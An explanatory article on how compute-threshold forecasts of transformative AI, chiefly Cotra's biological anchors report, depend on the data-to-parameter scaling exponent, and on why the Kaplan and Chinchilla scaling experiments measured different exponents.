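# How Compute-Threshold Forecasts of Transformative AI Respond to Changes in the Data-to-Parameter Scaling Exponent

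## How a forecast gets from model size to a date

Compute-threshold forecasts try to date the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. They treat computing power as the main obstacle. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a capable enough model, projects how much a developer could afford each year, and looks for the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It uses the human brain as a guide to how large the model would have to be.

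In the central part of the argument, a forecaster chooses a model size, estimates how much data it takes to train a model of that size, multiplies the two together with a constant to get the computation required, and then finds the year in which someone can pay for it. Size comes first because nobody has built the model, so nobody can measure how much computation its training takes, but the brain offers a rough hint about its size (Cotra's central guess was about 3 × 10^14 parameters). *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. A larger model needs more computation for every trial and also tends to need more trials. The data exponent, the subject of most of the dispute, describes how fast the number of trials grows with model size.

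### The quantities involved

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, P, is the model's size. Training shows the network many examples, called data points, and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to improve its guesses. D is the number of data points. For a language model, the data points are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports about 1.4 tokens per word in the web text it used.

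Loss is a model's average prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss is high when it assigns a low probability to the token that actually does. Loss falls slowly with scale. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of parameters cut it by about 5 percent when nothing else limited performance. Loss can never reach zero because text is not perfectly predictable.

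A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP per second is a different quantity that measures hardware speed. The totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude more than 10^23.

### Six operations per parameter per token

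When a network processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. This forward pass therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The sum is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Kaplan and colleagues derived the rule for the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. They left out some smaller parts of the computation, such as the part that depends on how much text the model has in view, but these change the total little. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind did the full count for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and found totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times what the rule gives.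 The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the rule.

DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP under the rule. Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. By design, the two took about the same compute to train, although Gopher is four times the size of Chinchilla. Converting between a model's size and its compute budget therefore requires specifying the amount of training data.

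The rule needs adjusting in two cases. If developers train on the same data several times, the compute rises with the number of passes. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts only those.

Cotra's own formula looks different but has the same structure:

Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much as a person would in one second. H is the effective horizon length, or how much experience, in subjective seconds, the model needs for one useful piece of feedback. F × H is the compute needed for one data point, which corresponds to 6 × P in the simpler rule, and K × P^α is the number of data points. Within one type of network, the number of FLOP per parameter stays roughly constant as the network grows,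 so F rises roughly in proportion to P. For a given horizon, both formulas therefore make training compute proportional to model size times the amount of data.

### How much data a given size requires

The number of data points is the quantity that forecasters know least about in advance, since it concerns a model far larger than any on which they have measurements. The usual assumption is a power law:

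D = K × P^α

Under a power law, multiplying the model size by a given factor multiplies the data requirement by a factor that depends on the exponent α but not on the starting size. Doubling the size doubles the data requirement if α is 1 and raises it by 74 percent if α is 0.8. The coefficient K sets the level of the data requirement. When α is 1, K is the number of tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues project 20.2 billion tokens for a model of one billion parameters, which puts K at about 20.

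Both constants have to come from models that people have actually trained. It helps to write the law so that this is visible. Suppose experiments show that a model of size P0, the reference size, needs D0 data points. Then

D = D0 × (P / P0)^α

At the reference size P0, the ratio in brackets is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so forecasters who use different values of α get the same data requirement. The gap between their estimates grows as model size moves away from P0. A model 100 times the reference size needs about 40 times the data if α is 0.8 and 100 times the data if α is 1. Training compute is proportional to model size times data, so it rises by a factor of about 4,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

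| Size relative to P0 | Data at α = 0.8 | Data at α = 1 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 63,000 | 1,000,000 | 16 |

The last column applies to training compute as well as data, because model size is the same in both cases. The gap, in orders of magnitude, equals the difference between the exponents times the number of orders of magnitude between P and P0. Here that is 0.2 orders of magnitude for every factor of ten in size. Below the reference size, the higher exponent gives the smaller requirement.

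Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 10 billion parameters should train on 205 billion tokens and one with a trillion parameters on 21.2 trillion. Parameters therefore grow by a factor of 100, tokens by 103, and training compute by about 10,000, from 1.23 × 10^22 to 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. If the data-to-parameter exponent were 0.8, with the same 10-billion-parameter starting point, the trillion-parameter model would need only about 8.2 trillion tokens. The trillion-parameter estimate is an extrapolation, because the largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters.

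The compact form D = K × P^α hides the reference size inside K, which equals D0 / P0^α. Anyone who changes α therefore has to recompute K to keep the law passing through the known point. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 without changing K is equivalent to placing the reference at a model with one parameter, and it multiplies the data requirement for a model of 10^14 parameters by about 630. With the reference at 10^11 parameters, roughly the size of the largest language models of 2020, the same change in α multiplies the requirement by about 4.

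### Two notations for one relationship

The experimental papers mostly do not report α. Their question is a developer's question: given a fixed amount of compute, how should one split it between size and data to get the lowest loss? A model that is too large for its budget sees too few tokens to make use of its capacity, and one that is too small runs out of capacity to absorb the tokens it sees. The best split between these extremes is compute-optimal training, and the papers describe how it changes as the budget grows:

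P ∝ C^s and D ∝ C^(1−s)

The two exponents add up to 1 because C ≈ 6 × P × D, so whatever part of an increase in compute does not go into size has to go into data. To convert, turn the first relation round to get C ∝ P^(1/s), then put that into the second:

D ∝ P^((1−s)/s), so α = (1−s)/s

Kaplan and colleagues found s = 0.73, which gives α = 0.37. Hoffmann and colleagues found s = 0.50 by their first method, which gives α = 1. With ten times the compute budget, a developer following the first result would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times the data, while one following the second would multiply both by 3.2. Since s = 1/(1+α), Cotra's α of 0.8 corresponds to an s of about 0.56.

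Small differences in s become larger ones in α, which is easy to miss when reading the papers.

| Measurement | s (size) | 1−s (data) | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, computer code | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, second method | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, third method | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.17 |

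The third of those methods fits a formula for the loss itself:

L = E + A/P^a + B/D^b

E is the error an ideal predictor would still make, the second term is the error added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the error added by training on a finite amount of data. At the best split, shifting a little compute between size and data no longer lowers the loss. This happens when a × A/P^a equals b × B/D^b, so D grows as P^(a/b). The data exponent is therefore the ratio of the two loss exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values, 0.34 and 0.28, give a ratio of about 1.2, which matches the last row of the table within rounding.

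Both papers use N for the number of parameters, and the DeepMind paper uses α for the loss exponent written here as a. Kaplan and colleagues also give a figure of 0.74, which is easy to confuse with their 0.73 but has a different meaning. The 0.74 figure is already an exponent of data on model size, so it needs no conversion. It describes how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, that is, learning the quirks of its training set at the expense of new text. By that rule, a model 8 times as large needs about 5 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues note that following the rule does not typically give the most efficient use of compute.

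### From compute to a year

Once P is chosen and D is estimated, the multiplication gives a threshold in FLOP. Turning that threshold into a date takes three more projections, which Epoch AI lists in a 2022 summary of Cotra's report: how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result, how fast the price of compute falls, and how much developers are willing to spend on a single training run. Epoch AI's later forecast also ends by comparing the compute needed with the compute available, but it estimates the compute needed using a different method.

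The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes this final step as "simple division". The growth rate used is for effective compute, which is available compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the threshold is 10^30 FLOP, the largest affordable run today is 10^26, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The gap of four orders of magnitude then takes four years to close. At 4.4-fold a year, which is how fast training compute has grown since 2010 according to Epoch AI, it would take a little over six years. In practice, forecasters use ranges instead of single values, so the result is a probability for each year.

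All this assumes that compute is what limits developers. Karnofsky points out that a training run also takes researchers, experiments and a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the relevant task, and any of these could be harder to get than the hardware. Even so, training compute tracks ability well enough that Epoch AI calls it a useful proxy for what models can do, and the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

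The proxy is less reliable when developers change how they divide their compute between model size and data. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla, a smaller model, scored 67.6 percent. Both used about the same training compute, but Chinchilla did better because more of its compute went into data. A threshold that fixes model size misses this gain, while one that fixes the level of performance accounts for it. When new experiments revise the data exponent, readers of a forecast therefore need to know how far and in which direction its threshold moves, and whether a model that crosses the new threshold will have the abilities that the old threshold represented.

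## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and its exponent of 0.8

Cotra estimates training compute as F × H × K × P^α. She bases the model's speed (F) and size (P) on estimates of the human brain. K and α, the two constants that determine the data requirement, come from experiments on neural networks, with some theory. There is very little evidence about the effective horizon length (H), and she considers every value from one second to several years plausible.

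### From the brain to a model's size

The unit of time in F is the subjective second. For a language model, Epoch AI explains, this is the time it takes to process three or four words, about as many as a person reads in a second. Cotra's estimate of F starts from synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 of them, and each carries a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second. She then asks how much arithmetic would be needed to replace this activity if evolution were still to produce roughly human-level intelligence. Her range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^16 FLOP per second, with a central estimate of 10^15.

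For the model, Cotra uses 10^16, ten times as much, mainly because engineers tend to do worse than natural selection. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who advised her, compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the human versions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. But a useful model would not need all the skills that helped animals survive. Cotra also compared AI models with animals whose brains do about the same amount of computation. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft, seemed to her about as sophisticated as a bee. She chose the factor of ten by weighing these considerations, and she puts a wide range of uncertainty around it.

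Cotra derives the model's size from F using the roughly constant amount of arithmetic per parameter, which in typical networks is 1 to 100 FLOP per forward pass. She expects a model working at human speed to make 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second. Ten would match a fighter pilot's reactions, and a few are enough to speak or read at a normal pace. Each parameter then accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per subjective second, so a model that performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second needs between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She leans towards the smaller sizes because smaller models need less data, so researchers would try to use fewer parameters. For simplicity, she divides F by about 30, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

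Because P is derived from F, an error in the brain estimate affects training compute both directly and through the data requirement. If F should be ten times higher, P should be too, and the data requirement rises by a factor of 10^α. Training compute then rises by a factor of 10^(1+α), which is about 63 when α is 0.8 and 100 when α is 1. A higher exponent therefore makes the forecast more sensitive to the brain estimate.

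### The choice of 0.8

Cotra began her estimate of the exponent with learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs. Many results in that field imply that the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so α would be 1. She treated this as a weak prior, a starting assumption that moderate evidence can shift. Such theorems usually cover the worst case, and real networks often do better.

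The evidence came from two sets of experiments. Kaplan and colleagues' results on language models give an α of 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) covered a wider variety of tasks, including language modelling, and its results give an α of 1.39.

| α | Origin | What it measures | Data for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
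| 0.37 | Kaplan and colleagues | Data to use when a developer gets the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget | 2.3 times |
| 0.74 | Kaplan and colleagues | Data needed to keep overfitting small | 5.5 times |
| 1 | Learning theory | Data needed to reach a given accuracy | 10 times |
| 1.39 | Hestness and colleagues | Smallest data set that a model cannot overfit | 25 times |

The exponent of 0.37 is low because Kaplan and colleagues found that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model and stop training long before that model has learned all it could. Hestness and colleagues looked for the point at which a model can no longer memorise its training examples, and they did not use regularisation, which discourages memorising. A large network can memorise a great deal, so the amount of data needed to reach this point grows quickly with model size.

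Cotra gave more weight to Kaplan and colleagues, who used regularisation and asked a question closer to hers, about how much data it takes to reach a target level of performance. She settled on a broad distribution with a median of 0.8, a little above the 0.74 and below the theoretical 1. In the third part of her report, she describes this as scaling "close to linearly" with parameter count.

The forecast depends on how much data a brain-sized model needs before it is capable enough to be transformative, and none of the four figures measures that. The 0.37 comes closest to describing a developer who watches costs, and the 0.74 to describing one who has already chosen a model size and wants to make good use of it. The exponent of 0.8 is a judgement that combines answers to different questions, so no single experiment could have confirmed it.

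Moving from the lowest exponent in the table to the highest multiplies the data requirement of a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters by about 2,000, if the power law passes through GPT-3's parameter count and training data. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, so the larger model is about 1,700 times its size.

Cotra estimated K, the other constant, from existing training runs. Her uncertainty about K also covered how many times a model would see each data point, which she expected to be close to one. Most of the evidence came from language models. Fitting the law to reinforcement learning instead, in which a model learns by trial and error, can change the result by about an order of magnitude.

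### Effective horizon length

Training works by making small changes to a model and keeping those that help. The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, feedback arrives almost at once. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* contrasts balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback arrives in less than a second, with running a company, where it can take months or years. Their horizons could differ by eight orders of magnitude.

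Doubling the horizon H doubles training compute. Cotra assumes the exponent α is the same at every horizon, so the number of months-long attempts needed to learn a new skill grows with model size in the same way as the number of words needed to train a language model. This is a strong assumption, since the experiments behind her α had feedback on every example. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* describes later experiments on video games and on a toy task built from images of handwritten digits. In the toy task, the data needed was not simply proportional to the horizon.

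Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently neural networks learn. GPT-3 trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet it was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. She argues that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. She doubts that researchers could design such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, so training would have to produce one, a process called meta-learning. Evolution did something similar over generations that lasted months or years, and it might take about as long to find out which of two similar models learns better.

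There are also reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human judges can reward a model for steps that tend to lead to good results later. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. Some long-range skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts about twenty, but it still beat human players because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

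Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. Cotra illustrates this with horizons from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last. A fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon of the whole task is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute in the second case. The entire disagreement over α has a far smaller effect, and Cotra calls H "currently my biggest source of uncertainty".

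### Multiplying the terms

Cotra handles this uncertainty by splitting the range into three parts, which she calls the short, medium and long horizon hypotheses. Within each part she treats every order of magnitude as equally likely.

Cotra's median scaling law for language models gives about 10^13 data points for a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, training then takes 10^29 FLOP for every second of horizon. The table shows this figure multiplied by the median horizon in each part, beside her published median.

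| Hypothesis | Range of H | Median H | Product of the medians (FLOP) | Published median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 3 × 10^30 | 10^31 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 3 × 10^36 | 10^38 |

The published medians are 3 to 30 times higher than the products. Part of the gap probably arises because Cotra combined whole probability distributions, in which a high F goes with a high P, and then rounded the results. Working backwards from her medians gives a data requirement closer to 10^14 than to 10^13. A power law with an exponent of 0.8 that passes through GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, gives 1.2 × 10^14.

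A worked example in the report implies a still higher figure. Cotra estimates the cost of training a model to master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She sets H at one hour, F at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, P at 3 × 10^9 parameters and K at 1,700. Training then requires about 6.5 × 10^10 data points and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (Her printed calculation uses 10^11 instead of the parameter count, but the answer matches 3 × 10^9.) She thought the price explained why nobody had trained such a model. With the same K, a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6.5 × 10^14 data points, 65 times the 10^13 in the calculation above.

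Anyone who recalculates the forecast therefore has to state which data requirement they start from. The choice raises or lowers all the neural network medians together but does not change the ratio between the results for two exponents.

The formula includes the compute needed to run the model but not the compute needed to simulate the world in which it learns. Cotra, as quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, said the two amounts were roughly equal for video games and saw no reason for the simulation to become the larger one.

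### Six anchors, four of which use the exponent

The three horizon hypotheses all use the brain's processing speed as their biological anchor. Cotra adds three hypotheses with other anchors and weights each of the six by her probability that its estimate is closest to the minimum compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Uses α |
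|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | No |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | Yes |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | Yes |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | Yes |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | Yes |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | No |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% | – |

These weights are from the report itself. Epoch AI's summary reverses the weights for the short and long horizons, giving 15 percent to the short and 20 percent to the long, and lists their medians as 10^32 and 10^37.

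The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, partly because neural networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons appeared. She assumes about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like that of a tiny worm, and multiplies their combined 10^25 FLOP per second by 10^16 seconds. Neither calculation includes a model size or a data requirement, so changing α does not affect either estimate.

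The genome anchor uses the exponent α. It keeps F at 10^16 but sets the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome, and assumes a horizon of 1 to 32 years. A model of that size is smaller than GPT-3, so applying the scaling law requires little extrapolation, and Cotra notes that uncertainty about the exponent therefore matters less here. The anchors that use α carry 75 percent of the total weight, but α has a large effect only on the three neural network anchors, which carry 65 percent.

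Cotra regards the long horizon as a cautious default, because it assumes that researchers find no shortcut around slow feedback. She gives about an 80 percent chance that the compute it implies, or less, would be enough. She favours the medium horizon, which would require shortcuts that shorten the horizon from months or years by two or three orders of magnitude, compared with five or six for the short horizon.

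She also assigns less probability to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. She reasons that if that much compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would have built it. She rules out anything below 10^23 FLOP and discounts values up to 10^27, which removes about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short horizon anchor's.

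The exponent, α, also indirectly affects the weights. Cotra doubts the lifetime anchor partly because a brain-sized model could meet it only if it needed far less data than existing trends suggest. The strength of that objection depends on α. If α is 0.37, the scaling law passes through GPT-3, and the horizon is one second, her formula gives about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which is close to the lifetime anchor's median.

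### When the compute becomes affordable

All the requirements above assume the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projects three trends from 2025 onwards.

- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and the amount doubles every two years. It stops rising so fast when it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy, and then grows with that economy at 3 percent a year. The ceiling is her adjustment of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.
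- **Hardware.** A dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. The price of compute halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude.
- **Algorithms.** The compute needed for a given result halves every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a total saving of one to five orders of magnitude.

The estimate of algorithmic progress started from Hernandez and Brown's finding at OpenAI that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly reduce the compute needed for a system that nobody has built. She had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies it as the one that was badly wrong.

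Under the first two assumptions, a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP is affordable in 2025, which is nearly eight orders of magnitude below the medium horizon median. The three trends together multiply effective compute by about 2.3 to 2.6 a year until spending reaches its ceiling.

For each year, Cotra compares the amount of compute someone could afford with the weighted mixture of anchors. The probability that this amount is enough is about 8 percent by 2030, passes 50 percent in 2052 and reaches 78 percent by 2100. In the 10 percent of cases where no anchor is high enough, she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century.

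The median is an estimate of when the compute needed for transformative AI will become affordable. Cotra thought obstacles outside the model could delay transformative AI and cheaper routes could bring it forward. She judged that these roughly cancelled out and rounded her overall estimate to 2050. The date also depends on the anchor. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, every anchor except evolution reaches a 50 percent probability by about 2060, and evolution reaches it around 2090.

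Cotra described the affordability figures as much more tentative than her estimates of the compute required. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that they nevertheless enter the model as single numbers, so her doubts about them do not widen the final distribution. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar kept Cotra's compute requirements, including α, but replaced the affordability figures with the median forecasts of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) in a 2022 tournament on existential risk. They expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years. With those inputs, the model's median date moved to about 2090.

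## Why two sets of experiments measured different exponents

Cotra relied on Kaplan and colleagues' experiments because they were the best evidence on language models in 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues also studied how to split a compute budget between model size and data, but found an α near 1, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.37. Later work attributed most of the difference to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and trained their smallest models.

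### The 2020 experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Most runs followed the same schedule of 250,000 steps. Each step processed a batch of about half a million tokens and then adjusted the parameters once, so a full run processed 131 billion tokens.

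Kaplan and colleagues plotted each model's loss against the compute spent training it. The model with the lowest loss at a given budget had the best size for that budget. The best size grew as compute to the power s. Before any correction, s was 0.88, which corresponds to an α of only 0.14. They knew that their large batches wasted compute, so they estimated how much each run would have needed with smaller batches. This correction lowered s to the published 0.73. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

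Developers acted on this by growing the largest language models from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters between 2020 and 2022, while keeping the training data at around 300 billion tokens.

The 2020 paper also gave a reason not to extrapolate its result very far. If data grows as slowly as the compute-optimal law recommends, the loss predicted from compute eventually falls below the lowest loss predicted for that amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two predictions cross at about 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, give or take an order of magnitude. They expected their laws to fail at or before that point, and Cotra's central model has 300 times as many parameters.

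### The 2022 experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the models in the earlier experiments had fewer than 100 million. They then estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways.

One method again used learning curves, but the researchers trained each model size, up to 10 billion parameters, at four different lengths. The longest run was 16 times the length of the shortest, and each run had a schedule matched to its length. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they identified the run with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to the results, which gave an s of 0.50.

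For the IsoFLOP (equal-compute) method, the researchers fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving each just enough tokens to use up the compute. They then fitted a parabola to loss against model size and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. The best sizes across the nine budgets gave an s of 0.49.

The remaining method fits the formula L = E + A/P^a + B/D^b to the final losses of all the runs and calculates the best split from the fitted constants. It gave an s of 0.46, which differs only slightly from the other two values, but the difference matters in extrapolation. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, the estimated number of training tokens is 216 trillion from the learning curves, 292 trillion from the IsoFLOP valleys and 1,426 trillion from the loss formula.

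The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the first two methods. In the learning-curve estimate, α is near 1, so the best ratio rises only from 20 for a model with 400 million parameters to about 22 for one with 10 trillion.

### What Chinchilla tested

Hoffmann and colleagues first checked their result on a small scale. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, their scaling law recommends a model of 2.86 billion parameters, while Kaplan and colleagues' law recommends 4.68 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

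The larger test used Gopher's compute budget, for which the three methods estimated the best size at between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla, at the top of that range, beat Gopher on both MMLU and BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks. On BIG-bench it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 and did worse on only 4 of 62 tasks. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text, although Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test material.

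Some of the improvement had other causes. Chinchilla's developers used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and stored the parameters more precisely during training. In a trial on a 680-million-parameter model, these changes alone lowered the loss.

Chinchilla is also weaker evidence about the exponent than its fame suggests. Its comparison with Gopher shows that, at one compute budget, 20 tokens per parameter works better than one. This tests the level of the data requirement, but two large runs with the same budget cannot show how the best ratio changes as budgets grow. The evidence for the exponent therefore comes from the 400 smaller runs.

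### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it from zero during a short warmup and then lower it gradually, which helps the model settle at a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues planned this decay for the full 131 billion tokens. A model that had seen 5 billion tokens had barely begun the decay, so its loss was higher than at the end of a run planned for 5 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that these higher losses made training on little data look less effective than it is and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

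They did show that the schedule affects the loss, which was noticeably higher when the planned decay was more than 25 percent longer than the run. But a higher loss does not necessarily change the exponent, and two papers from 2024 found that the schedule has little effect on it.

### Parameters left out of the count

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) traced most of the gap between the exponents to how the two groups counted parameters. A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left this table out of both model size and compute because the loss then followed a cleaner trend, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it.

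The choice hardly matters for a large model, but it matters a great deal for a small one. If developers make a network deeper in proportion to its width, the main body grows with the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only with the width itself. Pearce and Song fitted this relationship to the Chinchilla models:

P(total) = P(body) + 47,491 × P(body)^(1/3)

The embedding table accounts for half of a model with about 10 million body parameters and 3.5 percent of one with 1.5 billion. In the smallest models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, it would account for nearly all the parameters.

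Suppose the loss depends on the total parameter count. In very small models, the total grows only with the cube root of the body, so a researcher who counts only the body sees a large increase in size for a modest gain in capacity. Under the loss formula, α measured this way approaches a/(3b) for tiny models and a/b for large ones, or 0.32 and 0.95 with the constants that Epoch AI later fitted. The best body size therefore does not follow a power law in compute, and an exponent fitted to small models holds only for small models.

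To check this, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss formula to generate artificial learning curves for 20 models covering the 2020 study's size range. Counting only body parameters, they recovered an s of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used, compared with the original 0.73. They also trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. From these runs, they got an s of 0.49 (α of 1.04) when they counted every parameter and 0.74 (α of 0.35) when they left out the embeddings.

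Those models were tiny and had a context of only 16 tokens, so their results would be weak evidence on their own, but agreement with the calculation makes them more persuasive. In the same experiments, matching the learning-rate decay to several training lengths gave an s of 0.49, the same as with a well-chosen constant rate.

### Warmup, batch size and the last layer

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then changed the set-up one feature at a time. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text, in more than 900 runs.

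They started with the network's last layer, which converts its internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had left this layer out of their compute figures. Omitting it lowers the compute count by 94 percent for the smallest model in the new experiments and by 8 percent for the largest.

The next problem was the warmup, which lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, regardless of model size. For many small models, the best training length was shorter than that or not much longer. These models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, which inflated their data requirement and made the requirement appear to grow more slowly with model size. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters.

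Finally, they tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one optimiser setting for each model size. With batches of half a million tokens, the best small models had trained for only a few hundred steps.

| Set-up | s, RefinedWeb text | α | s, OpenWebText2 text | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 set-up reproduced | 0.835 | 0.20 | 0.864 | 0.16 |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 0.42 | 0.699 | 0.43 |
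| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 | 0.66 | 0.603 | 0.66 |
| Decay matched to run length as well | 0.571 | 0.75 | 0.574 | 0.74 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 1.01 | 0.518 | 0.93 |

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, changed s by only 0.03. The final set-up has no decay and still reproduces their exponent. The scaling law fitted to its results also predicts an optimal model size for Chinchilla's compute budget that is within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size, although the largest budget in the fit was about 23,000 times smaller.

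Porian and colleagues also approximately reproduced the published 0.73, getting 0.717. They kept the tuned settings, which stand in for Kaplan and colleagues' batch-size correction, but restored the long warmup and again left the last layer uncounted. By their account, the warmup and the missing layer together explain the gap between 0.73 and 0.50, whereas Pearce and Song can explain almost all of it by the difference in counting alone. The two papers attribute the gap differently, but both find causes whose effects shrink with scale. The embeddings and last layer are a small share of a large model, and a fixed warmup is a small share of its training run.

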